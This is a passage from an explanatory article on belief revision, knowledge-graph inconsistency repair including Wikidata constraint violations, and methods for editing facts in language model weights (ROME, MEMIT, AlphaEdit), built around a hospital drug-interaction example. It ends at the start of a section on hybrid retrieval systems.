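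Recovery is the most disputed postulate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he gives up even the belief that she had a child. He then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires him to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although his only source for this was the novel.

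This happens because his original belief set contained the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which was there only because he believed she had a son and a daughter. He can stop believing that she had a child without giving up the conditional, so he keeps it. When he later learns that she did have a child, he again concludes that she had a son and a daughter. In the same way, a hospital might discard an unreliable record that P takes B, then learn from a blood test that she takes some blood thinner, and find B back on her chart.

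Replacing recovery has proved difficult. One apparently weaker postulate, core-retainment, allows a contraction to drop a belief only if that belief helps imply p, but for belief sets it entails recovery. Severe withdrawal avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If someone believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, either giving up the first belief would force her to give up the second, or giving up the second would force her to give up the first.

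### Belief bases

The problem with recovery largely disappears if the system stores a belief base, a set of sentences without their consequences. The conditional about Cleopatra would not be in the base, so nothing would restore the belief about her children. Bases are also closer to real databases than belief sets are, because a belief set is infinite and gives "P takes B or the moon is made of cheese" the same standing as "P takes B".

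With a belief base, however, the result depends on how the beliefs are written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. A store of isolated triples from a language model would, like Abe's base, keep the belief about Smith's vote.

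The way an entry is worded can also cause unnecessary losses. If one entry reads "D is safe with B and with paracetamol", deleting it to give up the claim about B also removes the claim about paracetamol. *Finite Based Contraction and Expansion via Models* (2023) discusses this sensitivity to wording and points to "gentle repairs", which aim to preserve more information. A gentle repair could replace the entry with "D is safe with paracetamol".

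A base also allows a system to add the new belief first and restore consistency afterwards. Belief sets do not allow this order, because a contradiction implies every sentence, which makes all inconsistent belief sets identical. Adding first is often convenient. For example, a hospital can record the doctor's entry at once and investigate the conflict later.

### How hard revision is to compute

The difficulty of belief revision is usually measured by how hard it is to decide whether a given statement follows from the revised beliefs. Eiter and Gottlob (1992) studied this problem for standard methods in propositional logic in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*. They showed that such revision is Π₂ᵖ-complete, according to *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009). Complexity theorists generally expect Π₂ᵖ-complete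 problems to be harder than those in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. The program has to consider every preferred way of resolving the conflict, and confirming that one of them gives up no more than necessary can take another search.

Simpler knowledge is easier to revise. *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models* (2013) reports that for one well-known update method, the problem drops one complexity level, to that of NP and co-NP, when the store contains only Horn formulae, which are simple if-then rules like the hospital's.

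Another way to reduce the computation is to pick one of the preferred outcomes instead of keeping only the beliefs they all share. *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change* places this method lower in the hierarchy of computational difficulty. For the hospital, it would mean rejecting either the leaflet or the chart without a good reason to choose between them.

Sequences of revisions need not be harder to compute than single ones. According to *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021), a program can compute the result of a sequence that mixes the revision methods the paper covers, using a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems. But the program needs the history of revisions, and shortening that history safely is difficult. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) examines whether dropping an old revision would leave the current beliefs unchanged.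 For one common method, lexicographic revision, that question is coNP-complete, or about as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

### Repairing an ontology

An ontology is a set of general statements about classes and relations, such as "no person is equipment". Engineers who maintain ontologies and knowledge graphs usually have to decide what to give up when they find an inconsistency. Until someone resolves the inconsistency, a hospital's knowledge base would imply that patient P may take any drug.

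*Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph in which Bob is a person and Robby is a robot. An extraction error adds the triple (Bob, belongs to, Robby). This conflicts with three other statements: Bob is a person, only equipment can belong to someone, and no person is equipment. Together the four form what Nentidis and colleagues call an explanation, an inconsistent set of statements that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The same triple creates a second explanation, because only people can own things and Robby, as a robot, is equipment.

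To repair the graph, an engineer has to remove at least one statement from every explanation. *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) proves that this procedure can produce every optimal repair that only deletes statements. In belief revision, the equivalent for belief bases is kernel contraction, which removes at least one belief from every minimal set that implies the unwanted belief.

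In the robot example, both explanations contain the false triple and the statement that no person is equipment, so an engineer could restore consistency by deleting either the triple or the statement. Deleting the triple removes the error, but deleting only the statement leaves it in place, and the graph then implies, without contradiction, that Bob is a piece of equipment.

The number of possible repairs can also grow exponentially. If 30 patients' files each contain one clash between two entries, there are 2³⁰ repairs, or more than a billion. *Verification of Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)* (2013) describes a cautious alternative that keeps only the facts that every repair shares. This produces a single result, but here it would discard all 60 clashing entries, including the true ones.

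Finding the explanations is also difficult. Nentidis and colleagues report that exhaustive methods do not scale to large graphs. One faster method examines the statements about each individual separately, so it would miss the first conflict if the graph recorded Bob's ownership under "Bobby" and stated elsewhere that Bob and Bobby are the same person. A hospital could have this problem with a drug listed under both its brand name and its chemical name.

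Some researchers include the missing information in the definition of a repair. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) assumes an oracle, in practice a domain expert, that can say whether each general statement is true, and lets a repair remove only statements the oracle rejects. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) notes that the intended repair may need more edits than the smallest one. For graphs that describe a physical system, choosing the right repair may also require evidence from outside the graph and its rules. In P's case, phoning the doctor would be the quickest way to get that evidence.

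### Checking Wikidata

Wikidata has more than 110 million items and uses constraints such as "a place of birth must be a location". *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) explains that constraints only signal that something is questionable and add nothing directly to what the graph means. Volunteers decide what to do about each violation.

Estimates of how much is wrong vary enormously:

- *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found that 0.76% of the statements it checked against ordinary type constraints, which restrict what kind of thing can have a property, violated them.
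- Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald (2026), in *WiCleanData*, put the current number of type violations at about 6 million.
- Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, had counted 34.3 million in a 2023 copy, using a different method.
- Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled items from six fields and found misused class links affecting at least 40% of them in most fields, and nearly all in some.

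None of these figures is an error rate. Zhao and Takeda applied a deliberately strict test and warn against reading their results as the share of unreliable data. Many of the statements that Peng and colleagues counted are true. For instance, Wikidata flagged the statement that Max, an animal actor, has *The Mask* as a notable work, because the constraint's list of permitted types did not cover him.

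A single mistake can also produce thousands of violations. *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) reports about 10 million cases in which something belonged to two classes that are supposed to have no members in common. It traces the class-level conflicts to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes at which each conflict appears. More than 10,000 of these culprits arose because editors had used "gene" for both a sequence of letters, which is abstract, and a physical molecule. Sometimes the rule itself was wrong, as when Wikidata divided vehicles into classes for land, water, air and space that could not share members, even though a seaplane is both a water vehicle and an air vehicle.

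Ferranti and colleagues examined how often editors resolve a violation by changing the rule. They compared copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023 and looked at what had changed wherever a violation had disappeared. The percentages below are shares of the repaired violations, and they can overlap because editors may have made several relevant changes.

| Constraint | Main change to the data | Main change to the rule |
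|---|---|---|
| Certain values are forbidden | Deleted the statement: 92% | Deleted the rule, or shortened its list: 11% each |
| The value must be of a certain type | Added a missing statement: 52% | Replaced part of the rule: 38% |
| The subject must be of a certain type | Added a missing statement: 12% | Replaced part of the rule: 63% |
| Two kinds of statement conflict | Deleted the statement: 17% | Removed an item from the rule: 80% |

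Changing a rule can resolve many violations and also create many. Editors changed the list of occupations that Wikidata accepts for a film's cast members, which resolved 396,000 violations, but 863,000 new ones appeared under the same constraint. Ferranti and colleagues also found that editors frequently delete constraints that produce many violations. The number of violations may therefore fall only because Wikidata has stopped checking for some of them.

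### False without being inconsistent

A store can pass every consistency check and still contain false statements. Two statements can contradict each other only if the store contains a rule under which they cannot both be true. A graph of plain triples with no such rules cannot contradict itself, however many of its triples are false. Knowledge graphs contain few of these rules. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found only 758 statements declaring classes disjoint in Wikidata, which has millions of classes.

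Stricter enforcement helps only with errors that break a rule. Peng and colleagues built a version of Wikidata in which every fact satisfies its type constraints. They used language models to help simplify the class hierarchy, then dropped the 7% of facts that still didn't fit, leaving about 420 million. But if an entry listed Marseille as the birthplace of someone born in Lyon, the error would remain, because Marseille is a location and so satisfies the constraint.

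The hospital's belief 1 would pass too. It relates two medicines, as a statement about drug interactions should. Before the safety notice arrived, nothing in the store contradicted it, so no consistency check could have found the error, however long it ran.

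## The case for editing weights: ROME and MEMIT

Once a pharmacist knows that belief 1 is false, a hospital with an explicit store can correct it by changing one triple. If the assistant is a language model, someone has to edit the weights instead. The best-known methods are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which changes thousands at once.

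### Why correct a fact inside the network

The argument for editing weights is that they already hold much of the knowledge we want. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts it tested, although they fail to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly. A hospital that buys such a model gets far more medical knowledge than its staff could enter by hand, along with some errors. If only a few facts are wrong, correcting them in the weights is less work than rebuilding everything else in an explicit knowledge base.

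An edit also doesn't slow the model down. The new weights replace old ones in a matrix of the same size, and there is no database to search or extra text to read. Not needing a lookup matters most when nothing prompts one. A model drafting P's discharge letter may rely on belief 1 without looking up interactions, and a correct database entry would help only if the system fetched it. A change to the weights could, at least in principle, affect the letter anyway.

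Editing takes much less computation than training a new model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a single workstation graphics card. ROME took about four seconds per fact, and MEMIT made 10,000 edits in under seven and a half hours.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) think model editing is necessary, but in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* they describe its foundations as shaky because it inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision, such as how to choose between several ways of accommodating a new fact. Edit requests also usually come without a source or evidence, so the model has no basis for weighing them against its existing beliefs. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a language model has a single set of beliefs to edit, since it may reproduce the views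 of different authors in different contexts.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless write that model editing "demands a solution", because people need to be able to control the knowledge in language models. They judge that changes to pretraining or fine-tuning have not dealt efficiently with outdated knowledge, sensitive information and individual mistakes in models. This argument is weaker if a system can reliably override its weights with facts from an external store, but a false belief left in the weights can still influence the model whenever the override fails.

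The simplest way to change a belief in the weights is fine-tuning, which continues training on the corrected statement until the model produces it. This usually installs the new answer but often changes answers about similar subjects too. Learned editors are meant to avoid this by using a second network trained to calculate the weight change. One of them, MEND, converts the change that fine-tuning would make into a more targeted one. It is very fast, but it must be trained before use and works poorly with many edits at once. Hase and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning limited to very simple weight changes, which earlier work they cite found competitive with ROME.

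### Causal tracing

ROME's designers first tried to find out which parts of a model matter when it recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through a model three times. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The program saves the hidden state, the running list of numbers, for every token at every layer.
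2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

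If restoring that one state makes "Seattle" likely again, the state carries information the model needs for the answer. The program repeats the third run for every token and layer to map the effect of restoring each state.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already knew. On average, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, or nearly half of the loss. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

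Meng and colleagues next separated the effects of the feed-forward parts from those of attention. Restoring one layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then restored a hidden state but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Under this condition, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher ones still did. The useful information therefore seems to depend on the feed-forward parts of the middle layers.

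From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in an encoding of the subject and add memorised properties of it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store a fact equally well, so an editor would need to change only one.

The pattern is an average, and individual facts can differ from it. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. But the main result appears in newer models too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the tracing on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four showed the same site in the feed-forward parts of early-to-middle layers.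 The Qwen model and the diffusion model built from it also showed a smaller contribution from early attention.

Tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not which weights hold the fact. The best layer to trace is not necessarily the best layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined this mismatch, which led Park and Jo to choose their layers by trying them.

### How ROME writes one fact

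ROME changes W, the second of two weight matrices in the feed-forward part of one middle layer. The first matrix helps turn the layer's input into a long list of numbers, and W turns that list into the output. ROME treats W as a memory in which the list is a key that identifies the subject, and the output is a value that carries properties of the subject.

The program finds the key for drug D, written k∗, by running the model on short texts that end with D's name and recording the input to W at the last token of the name. The words before the name affect this input slightly, so the program averages it over 50 random openings.

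The program searches for the new value, v∗. It replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial value and adjusts it in small steps until the model gives the desired answer. For D, the prompt could be "D taken together with B causes" and the answer "bleeding". The key depends on the subject and not on the question, so W will produce much the same value whenever a text mentions D. The value must therefore preserve D's other properties, such as being a painkiller. To encourage this, the search penalises any change in how the model continues "D is a".

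None of this has changed the weights yet. To work out the change, ROME assumes that training left W as the best possible fit to the keys and values it already stores. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the stored keys, and V a matrix whose columns are their values. The best fit minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², and a standard result of linear algebra says that such a W satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

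The edited matrix, Ŵ, should fit the old pairs as closely as it can while producing exactly the new value for the new key:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗.

The usual technique for minimising under a condition, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ.

C is symmetric, so multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the update:

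Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ.

The condition Ŵk∗ = v∗ then determines Λ:

Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W currently produces. The vector C⁻¹k∗ controls how strongly other keys trigger the change. C measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse steers the edit towards directions that few of them use. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The matrix Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ is rank-one because every row is a multiple of the same vector, which gave ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name.

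### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. In a value, the first number is how strong a painkiller the drug is, and the second is how strongly it interacts with B. Besides D, which has the key (1, 1), the memory holds four common painkillers that all have the key (1, 0), and a rarer drug, E, with the key (0, 1). None of these five interacts with B.

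Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). It maps D's key to (1, 0), meaning that D is a painkiller and does not interact with B. The second number is false, so the editor wants v∗ = (1, 1). The calculation runs as follows:

1. The five stored keys make C a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because four drugs use the first direction and one uses the second.
2. C⁻¹k∗ is (¼, 1), and multiplying it by k∗ gives ¼ + 1 = 1.25.
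3. The gap v∗ − Wk∗ is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Dividing by 1.25 gives Λ = (0, 0.8).
4. The update Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), so Ŵ has the rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8).

The table shows each drug's interaction score and compares ROME with a cruder edit that ignores C and spreads the change evenly over both directions.

| Drug | Key | Before | After ROME | After the cruder edit |
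|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the four painkillers | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| E | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both edits correct D. ROME's total squared error on the other five drugs is 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8, against 1.25 for the cruder edit. But ROME gets this lower total by putting most of the damage on E, which now looks as if it interacts with B. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so different drugs' keys can overlap much less than they do here. The example still shows that minimising total damage can be bad for a rarely mentioned drug.

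### How well ROME did in its first tests

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. Three scores matter most:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more likely than the old one.
- The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts.
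- Locality comes from prompts about similar subjects, such as other linebackers. It is the share for which the model still prefers the true answer.

For GPT-2 XL, the team tested each method on 7,500 facts, one edit at a time. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
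| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method could install the new answer, but only ROME's edits both held when the question was reworded and left the answers for most similar subjects unchanged. In a test of 2,000 facts on GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% for efficacy, 99.1% for paraphrases and 78.9% for locality.

The edits also affected free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. After the same edit with MEND, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too. When 15 volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with the limited form of fine-tuning, they were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's as more consistent with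 the new fact. But they found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent, which the automatic scores had not shown.

These scores set a low bar, because a model passes the efficacy test if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would write neither. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues, later reported a 38.5% success rate for single edits under more realistic testing, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports.

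ROME also edits each fact in only one direction. Changing a model's output about D doesn't change its output about B, so the hospital would need one edit for "D interacts with B" and another for "B interacts with D". A knowledge graph needs only one rule, that interactions are symmetric, to derive either statement from the other. Meng and colleagues also warned that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims that are probably false, as it did with Curie's vaccine. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain a model.

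### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

A hospital that receives a revised drug handbook may have hundreds of facts to correct. Applying ROME repeatedly works poorly because each edit slightly disturbs earlier ones. On GPT-J, ROME's scores had begun to fall by the 32nd edit. MEMIT instead calculates all the changes together.

Let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. ROME insists that the new value be exact. MEMIT instead adds the errors on old and new facts together and minimises the total:

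minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖².

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives, and notes that the looser condition is what gives a direct formula for a whole batch. Writing Ŵ as W + Δ, the best fit satisfies

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

The original matrix already satisfies WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves

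Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ.

If R stands for the gaps V₁ − WK₁, and C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

As with ROME, the old keys are unknown, so the program estimates C₀ from Wikipedia text. It multiplies the estimate by a factor, typically about 15,000. A higher factor preserves more of the model's other knowledge, but the model learns fewer of the new facts.

In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, MEMIT's formula with its looser condition raises D's interaction score to only 0.56, so the correction is a little more than half complete. The four painkillers' scores rise to 0.11 and E's rises to 0.44, which are smaller unwanted changes than under ROME.

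In practice, MEMIT makes up the shortfall by spreading each edit over several layers. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, the range where tracing gave the feed-forward parts the largest role. The program first searches for the hidden state that layer 8 should produce for each subject if the model is to give the new answer. It then works upwards:

1. It edits layer 3 to close one sixth of the gap between the current state at layer 8 and the desired one.
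2. It runs the model again, because a change in layer 3 affects every layer above it, and measures the gap that remains.
3. It edits layer 4 to close one fifth of that gap, layer 5 to close one quarter, and so on, until layer 8 has to close whatever is left.

Each of the six layers is meant to contribute one sixth of the change, and if one contributes less, the layers above it make up the difference. In Meng and colleagues' tests, editing several layers worked better than editing one, and editing late layers instead of these six worked considerably worse.

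The largest test applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to the same model. ROME made them one after another. The results below are for GPT-J, except the last row, which is for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
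| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| MEMIT on GPT-NeoX | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

MEND scored high on locality only because its edits left the model almost unchanged. ROME's three scores are what a model would get by choosing at random between the old and new answers. The fine-tuned model scored reasonably well but could no longer write usable text. MEMIT was the only method that installed most of the facts and left the model working.

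CounterFact tests edits that replace true statements with false ones, whereas a hospital would want the reverse. MEMIT also did well with true information. In a test of 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 26.4% before editing to 96.7% afterwards, or 89.7% when the questions were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. Within days of the American elections of November 2022, the MEMIT team had also edited the winners into GPT-J. The edited model ranked the new answers above the old ones in every case, and in 94% of reworded prompts. Another set of edits, covering which constellations 289 stars belong to, raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%.

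These results come from small 2022 models, and they don't show whether an edit also updates the other facts that depend on it. They were still a large advance at the time, because earlier work had typically handled a few dozen edits at most.

Park and Jo have since adapted MEMIT to diffusion models, where it worked well for one-token answers but much less well for longer ones. These models fill in an answer piece by piece, passing through half-finished states that the search for the new value had not included. Adding such states to the search restored much of the performance.

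### AlphaEdit: changes that old facts cannot trigger

MEMIT's formula balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, so each batch of edits disturbs some existing knowledge. These disturbances add up over successive batches, such as those a hospital would make over several years. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT's locality declined steadily as the number of separate edits grew.

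Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. If no stored key uses a certain direction, a change that responds only to that direction cannot affect any stored fact. Mathematicians call the set of all such directions a null space. AlphaEdit calculates a matrix P that keeps the part of a key lying in the null space and deletes the rest, so that PK₀ = 0. For any change Δ,

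(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

The stored keys therefore produce exactly the values they did before, however large Δ is. To find P, the program computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are its independent directions, and the eigenvalues, which measure how much the stored keys use each one. It keeps the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and sets P = ÛÛᵀ. The full update is

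RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new corrections do not undo old ones, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes. The program needs to compute P only once, and adding the projection to MEMIT takes one line of code.

In the two-number example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) use both directions, so the null space is empty and AlphaEdit could not correct D at all. If E were not in the memory, the second direction would be free. Ignoring the penalty on large changes, AlphaEdit could then raise D's interaction score to 1 and leave the four painkillers at exactly 0. Its success therefore depends on how many directions a layer's stored keys leave unused.

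Real layers rarely have perfectly unused directions, so Fang and colleagues counted any direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free, which makes the guarantee approximate. They also had to use a sample, typically 100,000 triples from Wikipedia, to represent everything the model knows, so the guarantee covers only knowledge that the sample represents. The sample might not represent a medical model's knowledge of uncommon drugs well.

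Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 98.9% for efficacy, 94.2% for paraphrases and 67.9% for locality, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. The difference was smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT's efficacy was 98.6%. AlphaEdit also preserved Llama's performance on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, while the rival methods had reduced it to near zero by then. But even with AlphaEdit, Llama's locality was 22 points below its score before editing, so the mathematical guarantee did not fully protect facts about the similar subjects that CounterFact tests, where interference is most likely.

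Suresh and Hariharan (2026) independently repeated the work in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. Using the official code, they confirmed the main scores on all three original models. On Llama 3 8B, for example, they measured 99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0%. They could not reproduce the reported text quality, because the edited models wrote incoherently. They found a probable fault in the code that generates text, but working around it helped only the unedited models. They could not tell whether the edited models' incoherence came from another fault in the code or from damage caused by the edits.

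They also tried newer models. AlphaEdit achieved 99.8% efficacy and 80.0% locality on Qwen2.5 3B, but efficacy was only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B and 48.9% on Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward part, so an edit's effect may be larger or smaller than intended. For Phi-3, Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the program mishandled a different arrangement of the weight matrices. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret, however, because the model preferred the false answers 46% of the time before editing.

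They then continued well past the 3,000 edits in the original study. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to chance, possibly because the edits had used up the free directions. GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits does not fit that explanation well, and Suresh and Hariharan say the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and it became worse at judging which requests to refuse.

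How much this limit matters depends on who is editing. A hospital that made ten corrections a week would need more than nine years to reach 5,000, and would probably have replaced the model by then. A company that maintains one model for millions of users could reach that number far sooner.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlphaEdit+* that AlphaEdit also struggles when a new fact conflicts with the knowledge it is meant to protect. Corrections often create this conflict, because the false belief may be part of what the model has stored. If the sample of protected knowledge includes pages that described D as safe with blood thinners, AlphaEdit will tend to preserve the association that the pharmacist wants to change. *AlphaEdit+* loosens the restriction so that an edit can disturb some protected knowledge when the two conflict, and it outperformed the original on both existing benchmarks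 and deliberately difficult cases. But loosening the restriction brings back part of the trade-off that AlphaEdit was designed to remove.

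## The case for hybrids: facts in a store, language in the network

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all rewrite weights that the network also uses for other facts, so each correction can damage something else. A hybrid system keeps facts in an explicit store and uses the network mainly to read and write language. To correct belief 1, a pharmacist would change the store and leave the weights unchanged.

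### Why keep facts outside the network

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argued that people should not rely on model editing to keep facts correct, however good the methods become. A language model learns to continue text plausibly. If most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California, a well-trained model should write it too, even though the capital is Sacramento. Some errors also can't be fixed by substituting a correct answer. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should reject the question, so editing which agency it names would not help.

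"Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon" refers to the number of facts. Wikidata had more than 107 million items when Pinter and Elhadad wrote, and facts change every day, faster than anyone could edit a model to match. People would have to choose which facts to edit and which to check afterwards, and would probably favour well-known subjects. An edit could then damage an obscure fact without anyone noticing, as ROME did to the rare drug E in the two-number example. The argument from scale is weaker for a hospital with only a few hundred corrections to make.

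When facts are kept in a separate store, correcting one means updating a database, and the system can cite the entry it used. Pinter and Elhadad would use model editing mainly for research into how networks work. Hase and colleagues discuss their critique but still consider model editing necessary.

Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, proposed a more ambitious store, written in a language designed for machines. Its entries would be graphs, like those in a knowledge graph, but with embeddings in place of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a meaning. It can stand for any word, or for something words describe badly, such as an image. An entry about D and B might capture how the risk of bleeding rises with the dose and the patient's age, which the triple (D, interacts with, B) leaves out. AI systems would translate existing text into this form, combine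 overlapping entries, and search the store by similarity of meaning. If many systems shared one store, a single correction could reach all of them.

Drexler expects such systems to be easier to interpret than today's language models. But people could not read the embeddings directly, so an auditor would need them translated into words, which might lose part of the meaning. A network that used the store could also keep other knowledge in its own weights, where the auditor would not see it. In the full report, *QNRs* (2021), Drexler expects the technology to develop step by step from existing methods.

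Existing hybrids mostly store ordinary text or triples. They differ in how much factual knowledge they take out of the weights, from none in ordinary retrieval to a large share in a limited memory language model.

### Ordinary retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves all the network's knowledge in place and adds text to its input. A program divides documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the program searches for the passages that match it best and places them before the question. The model then receives both as input and generates an answer.

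Even a simple hybrid can answer factual questions much better than the model alone. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a 360-million-parameter model four 100-word Wikipedia passages for each question. Its score rose from 25.4% to 52.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 1.4% to 17.9% on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are deliberately difficult.

For the hospital, the store would be a folder of leaflets and guidelines. Correcting the leaflet's claim about D and B would take more work than changing one triple, because several guidelines may repeat it and the pharmacist has to find them all. Belief 1 also remains in the weights and can still affect the output when the search misses the safety notice or never runs.

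### A memory of corrections

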